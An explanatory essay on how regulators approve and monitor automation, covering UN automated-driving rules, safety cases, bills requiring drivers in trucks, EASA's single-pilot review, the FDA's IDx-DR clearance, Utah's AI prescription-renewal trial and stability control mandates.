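In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a car's design before the manufacturer can sell it. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted common rules for approving automated driving (UN News, 2026). The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that have joined a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries in July that the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

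The United States and China belong to a separate agreement with a non-binding version, which each country can decide whether to write into national law (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). NHTSA asked Americans for their views in January (*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)). China has since drawn up its own rules, which take effect in July 2027. They require automated cars to be as safe as human drivers and to have an override that deactivates the system (The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

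The UN regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it sets no crash rate that would prove this. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Britain then proposed guidance that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human standard, as long as they explain their choice (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours.

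The two methods can give different answers about the same crash. In Santa Monica, Waymo's car did better than the company's model of an attentive driver, but an examiner using a list of behaviours might still fail it for its speed near a school. A regulator that accepts either method should expect companies to choose the one that favours them, and would learn more by asking for both.

### What a safety case adds to crash statistics

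A safety case sets out a claim about a system, an argument for the claim and the evidence on which the argument rests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line measure of performance. For a robotaxi, one small part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** On streets with limits of up to 35 mph, the car will not hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided.
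- **Argument:** The car detects people early enough to stop, predicts where they will go, slows down where they could be hidden, and stops safely if a sensor fails.
- **Evidence:** Track tests with dummies, simulations of past crashes, records of missed detections, and tests in which engineers disconnect sensors.

The regulator's assessor then looks for gaps in the evidence. An assessor of Uber's test car, for example, would have found no evidence that it could predict the path of a pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did.

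Regulators ask for a safety case partly because they have to decide on the first car before it has a crash record, and on each new software release before it has one of its own. A safety case can also cover failures that have not happened yet, such as a fault that affects every car at once. The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document the vehicles' safety as well as pass tests, citing the complexity of these systems.

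Regulators can also use crash statistics to detect a flawed safety case. Suppose a company argues that its fleet will have one serious crash in its first 10 million miles, and the fleet has five. If the company's figure were right, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. Some part of the argument is probably wrong, and because the company has written out each step, the regulator can ask which part.

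The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved, and had missed the fuel and hot-air pipes that probably caused the fire. A safety case is therefore worth little unless someone independent has the time, access and technical knowledge to challenge it.

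### Requiring a person in the truck

Some American state legislators have tried to require a person on board heavy automated vehicles. California's AB 316 would have required a trained safety operator in any automated vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more. The California DMV would have had to report on the technology's effects on safety and jobs by 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, so that legislators could reconsider the requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2023 because the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later. In 2025, Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill that would have required a commercially licensed driver, and legislators tried again the next year with HB 26-1286.

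AB 316 set a date for reviewing the evidence but no standard for ending its requirement that a person be in the cab. That makes more sense if safety was only one of the bill's purposes. The Teamsters union, which campaigned for it, also wanted to protect drivers' jobs. Protecting jobs can be a good reason for a law, but even a perfect crash record would not remove that reason. If legislators want a person in the cab for safety, the relevant evidence is how many crashes that person prevents, and neither side had a trial that measured this.

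Companies sometimes keep a person on board when no law requires one. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for one. Aurora maintained that its system did not need the observer.

California's 2026 rules take the opposite approach to AB 316 and let a company remove the driver from a heavy truck in stages. As with cars, the minimum test mileage proves little by itself. American trucks are involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a truck with a human driver would average less than 0.01 fatal crashes over the 500,000-mile minimum for a testing phase.

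### One pilot at the controls

Removing a pilot from an airliner's cockpit is a closer parallel to removing a supervisor from an automated car, because autopilots already do most of the flying while pilots watch. European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flew alone, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots.

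EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, decided in advance that the new arrangement had to offer an "equivalent level of safety", meaning that it must be at least as safe as two pilots working with today's automation. If car regulators did the same, they would compare a driverless car with the same car under an attentive supervisor. The British and UN standards instead compare it with a person driving an ordinary car.

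For EASA, Dutch and German researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed people in the industry and ran two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep. The other used an A350 simulator to see how a lone pilot handled normal flight and failures. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that when an emergency ended the second pilot's rest early, crews had trouble working as a team again, partly because that pilot had just woken and had missed so much of the flight.

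Pilots can already nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposed periods with one pilot alone at the controls would last two hours or more. Earlier research suggested that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The simulator experiment found that it had no effect on crew performance, but few pilots took part. The manufacturers also did not give the researchers details of the new systems meant to help, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

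EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot awake is as safe as flying with two. It named five concerns: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of a second person to check decisions, and physical needs such as using the toilet. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, and they had not met it. It did not find that flying with one pilot awake would cause more accidents.

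Accident statistics could not have helped much. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, so by the rule of three they would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident under the new arrangement to show an improvement. EASA instead wants manufacturers to develop cockpits that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove them first with two pilots on board. Those flights would show how often the technology fails while both pilots are still there to notice.

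Regulators had more evidence when airlines removed the flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners. Smaller jets had been flying with two pilots since the 1960s.

### An AI that reads the eye by itself

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of the harm. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then produces either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in a year.

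The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Beforehand, they froze the software and set two thresholds. The system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others (its specificity). Specialists at a reading centre determined who had the disease by examining more detailed images taken by professional photographers.

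Among the 819 patients with complete results, the AI detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded their thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity slightly below the 85% threshold. A regulator that required the whole interval to be above 85%, as in the tests against a margin described earlier, would have asked for a larger trial.

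The trial did not compare the AI with eye doctors doing the same job. In earlier studies with a similarly demanding standard, doctors who examined the eye directly found between a third and three quarters of cases. Comparing the AI with no examination may be more important, because the FDA estimated that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 100 people have the disease and half attend a perfect annual examination, which finds 50 cases. An AI that reached all 100 would find about 87. If it only replaced the examination for those who already attend, it would find about 44.

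So an AI can be accurate enough to justify adding it where nobody is screening, but not accurate enough to justify forbidding a better human examination. The FDA decided only whether the AI could be added, and cleared it only for adults not already diagnosed with diabetic eye disease.

Diagnostic AI is harder to monitor after regulatory clearance than cars are. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions that they learn about, but a patient whose disease the AI misses may notice nothing for years. A clinic could find such errors by sending a specialist a random sample of the patients in whom the AI found no disease.

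### Utah's first 250 renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state suspended some of its usual rules for the trial. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the AI asks about symptoms and other medicines before deciding whether to renew. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes addictive painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The AI passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

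In Utah, doctors review the AI's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, and after that it can renew drugs in the class without a doctor approving each one. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a good record with cholesterol drugs is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. But 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare, dangerous errors. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.2% on the error rate. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, on average, would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250.

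Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The plans therefore differed in about four cases, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The agreement rate also does not show whether the AI or the doctor was right, and the disagreements that matter most are those in which one of the two plans would have harmed the patient.

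Utah planned to follow safety outcomes, whether patients kept taking their medicine, and costs. Delayed renewals harm people, since patients who run out of a blood-pressure drug may stop taking it. To weigh that harm against the trial's safety risks, the state would need to compare patients in the trial with similar patients who renew through a doctor. It could do this by having doctors continue to review a random sample of renewals after the 250th.

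### Stability control, a compulsory technology

Electronic stability control helps a driver who is about to skid. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two do not match, the system brakes individual wheels and may cut engine power to return the car to the path the driver is steering. In April 2007 NHTSA required it in all new light vehicles, with a phase-in that ended in September 2011.

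Before requiring electronic stability control, NHTSA had good crash data because manufacturers had been adding the system to some models for years. Its researchers compared cars with earlier versions of the same models that lacked it. They used crashes between vehicles, which stability control affects less, to allow for differences in how much people drove. For the final rule, NHTSA estimated that stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. It expected the rule to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had the system, and to cost about $111 for a car that already had antilock brakes.

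NHTSA also set a track test so that manufacturers could not comply with a system that did little. At 50 mph, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other. The car's rotation must fall to 35% of its peak rate or less one second after the steering ends, and to 20% or less after 1.75 seconds. Most light vehicles must also have moved at least six feet sideways, which stops a manufacturer from passing with a car that barely responds to the wheel. NHTSA later estimated that the technology saved nearly 2,000 lives in 2015, when many older cars still lacked it.

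This is the best precedent for making automation compulsory based on crash statistics. The evidence matched the decision because NHTSA measured what happened when people drove with the system, then required people to drive with it. The requirement also changed little for drivers, who kept their cars, routes and skills. Manufacturers could include an off switch, as long as the system came back on the next time the car started.

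No comparable study supports a ban on human driving. Comparisons of Waymo's robotaxis with human-driven cars on the same streets do not show what would happen to the people a ban would stop from driving. Researchers could get better evidence by following drivers who choose to switch to automated cars and measuring all the crashes on their journeys before and after the switch, although these drivers may differ from those a ban would force to switch.

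### How close existing rules come to forbidding human control

None of these decisions bans people from doing a task they could do before. Eye specialists can still examine patients whom the AI could have screened, and patients in Utah can still ask a doctor for a renewal. Britain's authorisation scheme lets cars drive themselves but doesn't stop people from driving.

The UN rules restrict people inside an automated car somewhat more. As an example of a safeguard against misuse, Inside Global Tech describes disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. A passenger could then not grab the wheel on impulse, but could still choose to drive after the system had handed over control. The UN has also amended about 90 other vehicle rules to allow for cars without traditional controls (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).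 In the United States, NHTSA has granted Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox an exemption to deploy a car that does not meet some federal standards, according to AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026). Passengers cannot drive the car, although they can choose not to ride in it.

Aviation has a rule that excludes human control within narrow limits. In the thickest fog, airliners generally have to land automatically, because the pilots would see the runway too late to land by hand. Regulators approve the aircraft, the airport's equipment and the crew's training for these landings. If something looks wrong, the pilots can still abandon the landing and fly to an airport with clearer weather.
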